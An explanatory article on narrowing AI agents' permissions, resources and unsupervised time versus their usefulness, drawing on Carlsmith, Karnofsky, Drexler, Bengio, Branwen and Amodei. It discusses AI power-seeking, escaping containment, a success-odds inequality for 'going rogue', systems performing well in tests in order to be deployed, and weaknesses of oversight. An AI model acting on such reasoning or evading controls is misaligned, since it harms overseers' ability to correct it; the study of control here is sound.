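# The tradeoff between an AI system's usefulness and the limits placed on its situation

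## What it means to narrow an AI system's situation

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. What an agent can do depends partly on the system itself and partly on its situation, which includes its tools and permissions, the money it can spend, the time it has, and the people or programs that monitor it. Narrowing the situation means restricting it so that the agent has fewer opportunities to gain influence, money or access that its designers never meant it to have. For example, a company might let an agent read its accounts but not move money, or a laboratory might stop its agent every evening and check the day's work.

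Narrowing appeals to people who work on AI safety because it does not require anyone to build a system with perfect aims. But it also makes agents less useful, because the permissions that create opportunities for harm are often the ones an agent needs to do valuable work. People disagree about how much of AI's value would remain if agents stayed out of high-stakes settings, held no resources and never worked alone for long. Some think most of it would. Others think the most valuable uses are the ones that give an agent the most room to do harm. Still others would start with tight limits and loosen them as they gather evidence about the agent's behaviour.

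### Why an AI system might seek power

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report Joe Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith is concerned with systems that plan in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world good enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people. "Seeking" power here means that the system's planning selects actions for their results, which include gaining more power, and it requires no greed or other feeling.

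Carlsmith separates misaligned behaviour from ordinary failure. A system that tries to make money on the stock market and buys the wrong share has made a mistake while pursuing the objective its designers intended. Misaligned behaviour comes from a fault in the objective, and it can be competent. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. Misaligned behaviour does not always involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity only to town A, although its designers wanted it to supply both town A and town B. People in town B could suffer badly, but Carlsmith thinks the system is much less dangerous because it has not tried to take over extra computers or stop anyone from switching it off.

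The argument that a faulty objective leads to power-seeking rests on the observation that money, computing power, information and continued operation help with almost any objective. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options open to an agent, because a larger set of options is more likely to contain one that serves the objective well. He cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned strategies that depended on controlling the blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. This is modest evidence, because the environment was very simple, it is unclear how much planning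 went on, and the trainers did not try to discourage the behaviour. Critics of instrumental convergence include Thorstad (2026), who argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the usefulness of power does not show that AI systems would pursue it to a catastrophic degree.

Most people do not spend their lives seeking power, and Carlsmith argues that their circumstances explain a good part of this. Devoting their lives to founding a billion-dollar company makes little sense for most people, because the effort is enormous and success is unlikely. Most would, however, cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. They want the money just as much in both cases, but the cheque is far easier to get. On this account, whether an agent seeks power depends on how its objectives, capabilities and circumstances interact, so a developer who cannot perfect an AI system's objectives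 can still try to reduce power-seeking by changing its circumstances.

### Safe inputs and how to stay within them

Carlsmith calls a system fully PS-aligned ("PS" for "power-seeking") if it would not seek power in unintended ways on any input that the laws of physics allow. A system is practically PS-aligned if it does not seek power in unintended ways on the inputs it will actually receive, even if it might on others. An input is any information that reaches the system through the channels its designers provided. For a chatbot, that is mostly the user's text. An agent also receives input from the files it opens, the web pages it loads and the results its tools return, so each new permission lets in new inputs as well as allowing new actions.

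He then divides the work of achieving practical PS-alignment in two:

1. Designers must shape the system's objectives so that, on some set of inputs called X, pursuing them does not lead to unintended power-seeking.
2. They, and the other people who decide how to use the system, must restrict the inputs it receives to X.

If X covered every possible input, nobody would need to restrict the system's situation. As X shrinks, more restrictions are needed, and the range of work the system can safely do shrinks too. Suppose a firm has watched a coding agent behave well for months while an engineer reviewed each change. Those months provide some evidence of how the agent behaves under review, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if it found a working administrator's password in the middle of a long weekend with no engineer on duty. If that situation lies outside X, the firm must ensure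 that the agent never encounters it.

Staying within X is hard because nobody knows exactly what it includes. Designers have only the behaviour they observed in training and testing to go on, and Carlsmith notes that practical PS-alignment is easier to ensure the more closely real use resembles those conditions. But the world changes after testing ends, and the agent's own actions change it further. Better testing cannot wholly solve the problem, because if a system has more influence in real use than it had in the test, a sufficiently sophisticated agent might recognise the difference.

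### Options and incentives

An AI system's circumstances affect its behaviour through its options and its incentives. Controlling its options limits what it could do even if it tried. For instance, it cannot carry out certain kinds of hacking from a computer without an internet connection. Controlling its incentives leaves an option open but makes it a poor choice. A system might be able to lie, for example, but refrain because someone would catch the lie and the consequences would set back its objectives.

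Carlsmith gives the example of hiring a contractor called Bob. Each wants money for himself, but they can still do business. Carlsmith pays Bob, which gives him a reason to do the job, and withholds access to the company bank account, which removes one way to steal. Social and legal pressures make theft unattractive even if Bob finds a way to attempt it. The arrangement doesn't make Bob care about the company, and whether it works depends on what he is able to do. If Bob were a better hacker, he might be able to get into the account without the company knowing. Similarly, an AI system much more capable than its overseers might find options that they hadn't thought to remove.

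In an essay of February 2025, Carlsmith took the analysis further and conceded that his earlier work had left instrumental convergence too vague. Some incentive to seek power is not enough, he argued; one has to compare the best option that involves "going rogue" with the best option that does not. He lists what goes into the comparison in words. It can be put as an inequality, in which going rogue is the better choice by the agent's own standards when

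*s*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *s*)*F* > *N*

Here *s* is the chance of success, *A* is the value the agent places on the power it would get (Carlsmith's "ambition"), *I* is its aversion to what it must do to get that power ("inhibition"), *F* is its aversion to trying and failing, and *N* is its satisfaction with carrying on as normal.

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has about a 50% chance of getting away with it, which would bring her $10 million and a life on the run under another name. To illustrate her choice with invented numbers, suppose success is worth 100 to her, minus 20 for having to lie and steal, while failure is worth −150 and her present job is worth 10. At a 50% chance of success, the theft is worth 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 150 = −35, so she keeps her job. At 90%, it is worth 57, so she steals. Theft becomes the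 better option for her above about 70%, so a company that can't influence her character can still deter her by keeping her chance of success below that.

The inequality shows that a restriction can help without making success impossible. Carlsmith remarks that a person perhaps "could" rob the local drug store and get away with it, but that the difficulty of doing so still matters to the decision. Restrictions deter less as *s* approaches 1, because the term for failure drops out and only the agent's inhibitions and its contentment with the alternative hold it back. This analysis assumes that the agent weighs its options roughly this way and judges its chances fairly well. An agent that overrated its chances might make the attempt anyway. It would then fail more often, but a failed attempt can also do damage.

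### How narrowing differs from changing the system

A developer who wants less unintended power-seeking can also change the system itself, by limiting its abilities or shaping its aims. To limit abilities, a developer might build a system that is good at one kind of scientific research but bad at hacking and persuasion. Carlsmith thinks such a system would be much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. Shaping aims means training a system to turn down opportunities it could take. In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that the motivations that lead a system to reject rogue options matter most for safe instruction-following, more than its long-term goals for the world.

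Narrowing an AI system's situation leaves its abilities and aims unchanged. A highly skilled hacker is just as skilled on a computer with no network connection, and the protection lasts only until somebody connects it. This dependence on outside arrangements is a weakness, but it also makes narrowing flexible. The same model can work under tight limits in a bank and loose ones in a video game, and its owner can change the limits in an afternoon without retraining it.

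It is easier to say what a developer changes when narrowing a system's situation than what effect the change has. Carlsmith points out in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that a system's options depend on both its capabilities and its environment, so the same locked door can stop one system and not another. He divides the environment into the local one, where developers and users run the system, and the state of the wider world. He also distinguishes oversight, which notices bad behaviour and responds to it, from static barriers, and compares them to a prison's guards and the bars on its cells. Narrowing uses both oversight, such as having an engineer review an agent's changes, and barriers, such as not giving the agent a password.

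These methods can be combined. Carlsmith compares this to how societies prevent crime, partly by making it difficult and partly by teaching children that it is wrong. Improving an AI system's aims enlarges X, and restricting its situation makes a small X tolerable for longer.

### Stakes, resources and time

An AI system's owner can narrow its situation by stakes, by resources or by the length of its unsupervised work.

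Narrowing by stakes means choosing where the system works according to how much harm a bad decision could do there. The same model may be able to draft invitations and schedule power stations, but a bad decision would do far more harm in the second job. Keeping the model out of that job limits the consequences of its bad decisions, though it doesn't make them less frequent. It also usually means there is less worth seizing, which lowers *A* in the inequality above.

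An owner who narrows by resources limits an agent's money, computing power, accounts, credentials and network access. These resources are useful for ordinary work, but they also make up much of what power is. Carlsmith's examples of unintended power-seeking include acquiring money and extra computing resources, as well as breaking out of a contained environment. An agent with a small spending limit and one password starts further from gaining a lot of power than an agent with the company's credit line, so its chance of success, *s*, is lower.

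Limiting a system's time can make seeking power less useful, because power takes time to acquire and more time to use. Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task that must be finished within ten minutes. Extra computing power might help in principle, but there may be no time to break into other people's computers and put them to work. A deadline has this effect only on a system whose objective ends with the task. A system that plans past the deadline could still use its ten minutes for something that helps it next month, and Carlsmith warns that a very capable system can do a lot of harm in a short time. Short tasks also let a person check on the system more often, which is useful whatever its objectives are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and many other experts, warns that agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for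 people to step in before a failure causes harm, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* on the legal blog Inside Privacy. This difficulty applies to ordinary errors as much as to power-seeking.

An AI system's stakes, resources and time working unsupervised can each be limited separately. A system that answers one question from a surgeon in mid-operation works at very high stakes, but it has no resources and runs for only a few seconds. An agent that manages a simulated farm for a month has plenty of time and almost nothing at stake. The hard cases combine high stakes, ample resources and long unsupervised work, and they appear to include some of the jobs people most want to hand over, such as running a company.

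### An invented example: four permissions

How much usefulness is lost by narrowing an agent's permissions depends on how value and danger are spread across them. Suppose a firm can give a software agent permission to read its code, to propose changes, to deploy changes to the live product, and to run for a week with the firm's credentials. Each permission adds some value and carries a worst possible loss, measured in the same units. The numbers are made up to show the arithmetic. In the first version, most of the value comes from reading and proposing. The second keeps the same losses but reverses the values, so that most of the value comes from deploying and running for a week.

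| Permission | Worst loss | Value, mostly from reading and proposing | Break-even chance | Value, mostly from acting alone | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read code | 1 | 40 | none | 10 | none |
| Propose changes | 2 | 30 | none | 20 | none |
| Deploy changes | 50 | 20 | 40% | 30 | 60% |
| Run for a week with credentials | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 40 | 10% |

The worst losses add up to 453 units. A firm that lets the system only read and propose exposes itself to 3 of them, or about 0.7%. If reading and proposing provide 70% of the system's value, the firm keeps that 70%, and narrowing is well worthwhile. If they provide only 30%, the firm gets the same protection but loses most of the value.

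Let *v* be the value of a permission, *L* its worst loss, and *p* the chance that the loss occurs over the period in which the firm collects the value. The permission is worth *v* − *pL* on average, which is positive when *p* is below the break-even chance, *v*/*L*. For the week with credentials, the break-even chance is 10/400, or 2.5%, in the first version and 40/400, or 10%, in the second. A firm that puts the chance of disaster at 5% should refuse the permission in the first version, where it would lose 10 units on average, and grant it in the second, where it would gain 20. Reading and proposing have no break-even chance because their value exceeds their worst loss.

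The formula is crude. It assumes that the firm keeps the value even if disaster strikes. If disaster also wipes out the value, the threshold becomes *v*/(*v* + *L*), and the two figures fall slightly, to 2.4% and 9.1%. The formula treats a loss of 400 as four times as bad as a loss of 100, which is wrong for a firm that 400 would bankrupt and badly wrong for irreversible harm. It also adds up the values of permissions as if they were independent, but the right to deploy changes may be worth little to an agent that must wait for an engineer every hour.

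The firm could also grant only part of a permission. If it could issue credentials that capped the worst loss at 100 and still allowed the same work, the break-even chance in the first version would rise from 2.5% to 10%. Whether real tasks can be limited in this way without losing their value depends on the job and the limit.

Two people can agree on every loss in the table and on the chance of disaster, and still disagree about whether to let the agent run for a week. A firm that mainly wants bugs found and fixes suggested is close to the first version, while one that wants finished software by Monday and has no engineer on site is close to the second. The dispute over narrowing is largely about which of these firms the wider economy resembles.

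## The view that narrow deployment keeps most of the value

People who favour narrow deployment think most of the economy resembles a firm that mainly wants AI to find bugs and suggest fixes. In their view, AI is valuable because it can find good answers that people can then act on. Some would bar AI systems from taking any action. Others would let them act but deny them open-ended goals, or the freedom to run code outside limits set by people.

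### Tools that stop at the answer

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky made an early case for not letting AI systems take actions. He wrote it in 2012, when he was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The Singularity Institute was a non-profit that hoped to make a vastly superhuman AI safe by giving it the right goals. Karnofsky thought this plan had a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, however carefully anyone chose the goals, and that the institute had overlooked a safer design.

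His example was Google Maps. The program works out possible routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't pursuing any outcome.

Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the results it predicts from that action and from others that scored well. An agent carries out the action. Since the calculation is the same, a tool's answer should be as good as an agent's. The tool's owner loses the time a person needs to read the answer and act on it, along with anything the program could have learned by acting.

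Some people had already raised that last loss with Karnofsky, telling him that a program must gather data to score its options well, and that gathering data is itself a way of acting. He replied that a tool can treat *D* as fixed and, where more data would help, explain what someone should collect and why. Users could later drop some of these reviews in a particular field, once experience had shown that the program's proposals were sound. Others had told him that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals, and Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* develops that objection. Karnofsky thought the danger called for security measures against reckless builders, who would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of safe goals.

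Karnofsky's argument depends on separating the calculation from the action. Nearly all the software of the time allowed this. Watson, the system that had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its candidate answers with their scores. Karnofsky suspected the same would be true of much more intelligent systems, but he was not highly confident. He also assumed that the summary would be honest. If it weren't, the user might carry out a harmful action on the system's behalf.

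### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) suggests that systems of limited scope could together do everything people want from a general AI. He calls such a collection "comprehensive AI services". One service might translate documents, another design aircraft parts, and another develop new services when customers ask for them. Because the collection can keep growing, Drexler thinks it could cover as wide a range of work as any single general agent, without any individual service needing every ability.

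Unlike Karnofsky, he allows AI systems to act. His scheme includes self-driving cars and other agents with stable, limited tasks. He would do without a single agent that pursues open-ended goals in the world and keeps modifying itself to pursue them better. Each service would deliver, in his words, "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

Drexler's standard example is translation. A translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and geophysics, but its task ends once it has turned one text into another, and money or extra computers would not help it do that. He argues that training a system harder for a job like this can make it safer, provided that the training penalises the use of resources and any side effects. He compares this to engineering, where designing a vehicle for speed limits how many passengers it can carry, and vice versa.

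This part of the argument now looks weaker, because developers have found it worthwhile to train single language models that translate, write code and plan journeys. Drexler had expected cost to eliminate abilities that a task didn't require, so that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. A model trained for many tasks has abilities that any one job doesn't need, so the limits have to come mainly from its permissions and deadlines.

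Drexler also answers the worry that human supervision would cost too much: many copies of a system can share what one of them learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 delivery robots each meet the same 200 puzzling situations in a year. People would have to answer 2 million questions if every robot asked for help separately, but only 200 if each answer reached the whole fleet before the situation came up again. Sharing answers reduces the work most for repetitive jobs and least for jobs that differ every time.

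### Whether services add up to an agent

Someone could connect hundreds of bounded services to a program that coordinates them. The combined system might then plan, act and accumulate resources like the general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid, even though no single service could.

Drexler replies that a group of agents does not automatically behave as one agent. Theorists often describe a rational agent as one that acts as if it were maximising a single score, called a utility function. Drexler points out that very simple systems meet this description, including one that never acts and one that acts only once, so we can infer little about a system's ambitions from the fact that it meets the description. A group of such agents also need not maximise a common score. There is no standard way to combine their separate scores, and in game theory, rational agents can interact in ways that leave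 all of them worse off than they might have been.

He adds that people can set services against each other. One service can propose a plan while another looks for faults in it, and a customer can switch to a competitor of either. Treating all the services as a single agent ignores these options. Some services are also fixed functions, which return an output for each input and can't change their behaviour as part of a deal with another system.

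This shows that services need not combine into a dangerous agent, but Drexler acknowledges that they still might. He accepts that people could use the services to build a general agent and expects that somebody will unless others actively prevent it. He also thinks services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and calls for more research on the conditions that separate them. He thinks systems deliberately built to pursue open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, are especially difficult. Somebody must therefore limit what the coordinating program can remember, spend and connect, as well as limiting each service.

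### Recent proposals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) address the problem of honesty that Karnofsky's tool left open. They argue that training a system to imitate people or to maximise rewards can teach it to deceive, so removing its ability to act may not be enough. Their alternative, "Scientist AI", would have neither goals nor the power to act. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

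They suggest several ways to keep goals from returning. Developers would fix the training objective independently of the system's effects on the world. They could also ask the system for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. An election forecast, for example, can change how people vote, and asking this way removes any advantage in making self-fulfilling forecasts.

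Bengio and colleagues expect their proposed system, Scientist AI, to keep much of AI's value in science, including healthcare. They argue that researchers can use its probabilities to design experiments without using an agent. They also want it to help researchers build more capable AI safely. But they concede that agency "would be required to perform many of the tasks that humans execute". To recover some of that value, they would use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and block the action if the risk exceeded a level that people had chosen. This arrangement uses an agent again, and its safety depends on the quality of the estimates.

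The proposal is a research plan, and Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to pursue it. It goes against the direction of the industry, since leading companies, as Bengio and colleagues observe, are increasingly trying to build agents that can do almost any human task. The companies' plans are evidence against Drexler's judgement that the practical incentives for building general agents were surprisingly weak, but they don't show how much value bounded services could deliver.

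Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that AI is most dangerous when a single system combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A brilliant protein-design system that can do little else lacks generality, and a knowledgeable assistant that leaves every action to its user lacks autonomy. Aguirre would permit tools like these, and he expects them to provide most of the benefits people want from AI, including advances in science and medicine. He would limit computing power to help keep developers from building systems that combine all three properties.

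In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) propose withholding much less. They work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and sort systems by how much of a program's operation the model controls.

| Level | What the model decides | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | How the whole program runs |
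| Router | When to use each function | How each function works |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function | Which functions to carry out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | What to ask for at the start |

They oppose only the last level, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents now routinely write and run code, but one that works on a sealed computer with a fixed list of permissions stays within constraints that somebody set. On that reading of the definition, Mitchell and colleagues would allow many of the agents that Karnofsky's rule would exclude.

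They accept that stopping short of full autonomy means giving up some help. In their view, an agent helps more at each level because its user has less to do, and autonomy adds useful functions when the system is accurate. When the system is inaccurate, autonomy makes matters worse. A wrong answer can lead a simple system to choose the wrong tool, and in a multi-step agent it can set off a series of further errors. They based these conclusions on product claims, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, which they sorted by the human values at stake. This method gives some support to their ranking of risks, but it doesn't measure how much value a firm would lose by stopping at the multi-step agent.

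### Finding a drug candidate

Drexler argues that nobody needs to assign an AI system the whole job of curing cancer. He is responding to a thought experiment by the AI researcher Nate Soares, in which people tell a superintelligent system to cure cancer and its possible methods include stealing resources and kidnapping people for experiments. Research involves developing techniques, modelling cells, running experiments, allocating money and treating patients, and different systems could help with each. Laws and institutional rules already typically require human oversight of experiments on living subjects and of clinical treatment, so keeping people in charge of those steps denies AI systems little authority they could otherwise have had.

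Consider an invented company that wants a molecule to block a protein involved in some disease. Its AI system can predict and propose, but it has no budget, no laboratory account and no way to contact a supplier. The work might go like this:

1. The system ranks the proteins that a drug could target and gives its confidence in each. Scientists choose one.
2. The system proposes molecules and predicts how well each will bind to the protein, how toxic it is likely to be and how hard it will be to make. Chemists choose twenty and order them.
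3. Technicians make and test the molecules, check the results and enter them into the system.
4. The system revises its predictions and proposes another batch, favouring molecules whose results would resolve the most uncertainty. Chemists choose again, and the cycle repeats.
5. Scientists decide whether the best molecule is worth testing in animals and, later, whether to ask regulators for permission to test it in people.

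The system searches far more possibilities than the chemists could, and people handle every step that spends money or involves physical action. Waiting for those people adds time. If making and testing a batch takes 28 days and chemists need two days to review each proposal, ten rounds would take 300 days, ignoring the hour the system works in each round. An agent that could order its own molecules without review would finish in 280 days, saving about 7%.

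Now suppose the company installs a robotic laboratory that makes and tests each batch in two days. Ten rounds take 40 days with two days of human review per round and 20 without it, so letting the agent place orders would halve the time. Review accounts for *r*/(*r* + *t*) of the total, where *r* is the days spent on review and *t* is the days spent on the rest of the round, so its share grows as the other work speeds up. The chemists could save time by approving a type of molecule and a spending limit in advance, then reviewing only the exceptions, but that would give the system a small permission to act.

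Preventing the system from placing orders also doesn't protect the company from every harm. A bad toxicity prediction could still waste a year, and somebody could ask the same system for a poison. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can cause severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy.

### What the view must show

Narrow deployment keeps most of an AI system's value only if that value comes mainly from permissions other than those that give the system opportunities to gain power. This is true in the slow laboratory, where nearly all the value comes from the system's proposals, while the opportunities to gain power come from access to the budget and the supplier accounts. In the fast laboratory, permission to place orders adds much more value. Supporters of the view therefore have to show that letting a system act adds little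 value beyond that of its good advice, and that this will remain true as the surrounding work becomes faster.

Drexler argues that narrow deployment keeps most of the value in high-level strategy. If an AI system can make excellent decisions, he says, it can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one. A strategy can also authorise a rapid response in advance, as American nuclear strategy does. He accepts that the argument fails for missile guidance and high-frequency trading, where people are too slow and competition will push them to hand over control.

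It also requires people who can judge the advice. The drug company can test in a laboratory whether a molecule binds to the protein, even if no chemist understands why the system chose it. A board that receives a ten-year business plan has no comparable test. If its members approve every plan because they can't find fault with any, the system is in effect running the company, even though it is only allowed to make suggestions.

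## The view that the most valuable uses give AI the most opportunity

Some writers on AI risk think the most valuable uses of AI also give a system the most opportunity to gain power, so a developer can't remove much of the danger without removing much of the value. A board that approves every plan its AI system proposes has almost handed over control of the company. These writers expect many owners to hand over control deliberately, because an uninterrupted system delivers results sooner.

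The argument has four premises:

1. People and institutions have long-term aims, such as curing a disease or building up a business.
2. They will want AI systems to pursue those aims for them, with little human involvement.
3. Pursuing such aims well takes resources, access and long stretches of uninterrupted work.
4. A system that sought unintended power would need the same things.

### Demand for systems that pursue long-term aims

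People clearly have long-term aims. Carlsmith lists running factories and companies, managing scientific experiments and pursuing political outcomes, and he expects people to want all of these automated. Gwern Branwen similarly argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that customers want outcomes more than advice. A driver wants to be at her destination more than she wants good directions, and an investor wants money more than an excellent stock tip. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies build agents because their users want them and because it makes business sense.

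However, someone can want a result without wanting a single agent to pursue it for ten years. Carlsmith describes how a company might automate its chief executive's long-term planning with several simpler systems. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, and another generates plans that the first predicts will do well. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks for further systems. Together they do the work of a strategist trying to raise earnings, though none of them has that goal.

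A person could take over any of these jobs, and Carlsmith thinks this might be a useful check. But he expects companies to automate more of the process as the systems improve, because people are slower and would hold it back. He also points out that a person whose work doesn't constrain the rest of the process may add no safety. The demand for automation is therefore plausible, but a company could meet some of it with a setup that its staff can interrupt at several points.

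### Why an uninterrupted system might work better

Branwen's first argument for agents is that human involvement limits speed. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, then speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each of a trading program's decisions, so the program can never trade more than twice as fast, however much it improves. For the same reason, review caused a large slowdown in the drug company's fast laboratory.

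People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. According to Branwen, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the person on the other team made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves. Chess is unusually well suited to automation, since the rules never change and everyone can see who won. Letting the program play alone also gave it no money and no access to anything outside the game.

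Branwen's second argument is that systems learn better when they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program must find the temperature at which a material fails, to within 1% of the possible range. If it receives results from temperatures picked at random, it needs roughly 1/*ε* of them, where *ε* is the allowed error, so about 100. If it can choose each temperature, it can halve the remaining range each time by testing the middle, and it needs about log₂(1/*ε*) results, or 7. For an error of 0.1%, the numbers are about 1,000 and 10.

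A program also benefits from choosing how it computes and learns. It can concentrate on the informative part of an image, spend longer on a difficult question or adjust the settings of its own training. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, first learned to predict moves from records of human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which let it explore positions missing from those records. Branwen adds that an agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

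These examples show that freedom to choose can make a system more capable, but most of the choices happen inside a computer. AlphaGo could play itself without permission to act in the outside world, and a technician could run the seven temperature tests. A developer can therefore train a system as an agent and still deploy it with few permissions. Branwen's argument about speed is better evidence that limiting a system's permissions makes it less useful, because it concerns people who approve actions in the world.

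Carlsmith also warns against assuming that AI systems will need whatever people need to do the same job. He thinks such claims have a poor track record. For instance, the self-driving cars of 2021 managed without much of the broad understanding of the world that someone might have expected driving to require. Similarly, an AI system might be able to do a task without the long-term planning or wide access that the task seems to need.

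### The virtual biologist

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes benefits that depend on AI doing much more than giving good answers. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use the internet, order materials and control laboratory equipment. It works alone for hours, days or weeks on tasks people give it, asking for clarification when necessary. Millions of copies could run at once, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

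He predicts that such systems could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He thinks a small number of major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. Many are general techniques, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He believes that more talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune mechanism behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

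Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do, including running experiments, though he says people often misread him as describing a tool for analysing data. He says the system could run experiments by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people which ones to do, as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students. The second approach requires no robots or purchasing account, but it does require weeks of continuous work and people who generally follow the system's instructions. Such authority over people is itself a form of power. The arrangement is close to the one in the drug company if the scientists judge each proposal on its merits, but if they simply do as they are told, the system has most of the influence of an agent.

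Amodei's account of what limits progress also makes human review look less burdensome. Cells grow at a fixed speed, animal experiments can take months, and many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could produce a century of progress in one year. Where experiments are this slow, review adds little delay, as in the drug company's first laboratory. Review would be harder to sustain if thousands of copies proposed experiments at once, because the laboratory would need enough scientists to read every proposal.

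His forecast is an informed guess. He worked as a biologist, but he runs a company that stands to profit from such systems, and he says his list of expected advances isn't based on a rigorous method. His essay is better evidence of what a leading developer hopes to build than of how much progress would be lost if the virtual biologist could only give advice.

### Whether useful access is also dangerous access

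Carlsmith uses "power" to mean whatever helps with a wide range of objectives, so the premise that valuable work and power-seeking require the same things is close to true by definition. For example, a system that runs a factory needs money and computing power, which it could also use for other purposes.

Different jobs need different amounts of access, and some access is useful for only one thing. Permission to operate a microscope helps with microscopy and little else. Credit that a system can spend only on approved chemicals is worth less to a thief than the same amount in cash. The view that the most valuable uses give AI the most opportunity is strongest for work that nobody can specify in advance, because the owner doesn't know which permissions to withhold. Someone who asks a system to "grow the business" can't tell whether it will need to rent a warehouse, take out a loan or hire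 a lobbyist.

Uninterrupted time is harder to restrict to a single purpose. An agent given a week to try different approaches to a problem can also use that week to try other things. An owner can reduce the danger by checking the work more often, but this interrupts the work, which the owner may have wanted to avoid.

### Usefulness as a reason to deploy

People may not use an AI system that is dangerous. Carlsmith points out that if developers couldn't give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, we should expect few profitable robots rather than many robots that kill cats. Companies have good reasons to avoid disasters. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly, and customers cancelled orders worth tens of billions more.

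He is more worried about systems that do well in tests. Companies reject systems that misbehave openly. Those they deploy have followed instructions and produced something valuable, which makes them hard to give up, even though tests can't show for certain how they would behave in real use. A system with long-term aims might even perform well in order to be deployed.

He illustrates the pull of usefulness with a thought experiment about chimpanzees:

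1. Scientists engineer chimpanzees that are far more intelligent than people. They confine them to a laboratory and give them low-stakes puzzles, with food and entertainment as rewards.
2. The chimpanzees prove able to design vaccines, clean energy technology, cancer cures and military strategies. They will do this work if the rewards are right, but they don't care about helping people, and in some circumstances they would seize power to get more food and entertainment.
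3. A pandemic like Covid-19 begins. The chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine, so there is strong pressure to let them.
4. Other people want their help to win an election, make a billion dollars or defeat a military rival. Those who refuse to use the chimpanzees lose to those who don't refuse.
5. As people use them for more purposes, the chimpanzees gain influence outside the laboratory. Eventually they meet opportunities that make seizing power worthwhile, even if they were well contained and cooperative at first.

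Carlsmith thinks something similar might happen with AI, even if people strongly suspect that the systems would seek power in some realistic circumstances. To someone whose parent is dying of cancer, a risk that sounds like science fiction may seem less urgent than a possible cure.

The thought experiment shows how each decision could look reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the whole sequence is likely. The most sympathetic request is also one of the easiest to meet safely, because the chimpanzees could write down a vaccine design and stay in the laboratory while people made and tested it. Carlsmith would still count this as influence, since he includes influence through people who follow a system's instructions. But designing a vaccine gives the chimpanzees much less room to pursue their own ends than a military campaign does, and a trial can show whether the vaccine works before millions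 of people receive it.

### Research or ordinary work

Amodei expects many of AI's greatest benefits to come from research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagree in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They argue that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy.

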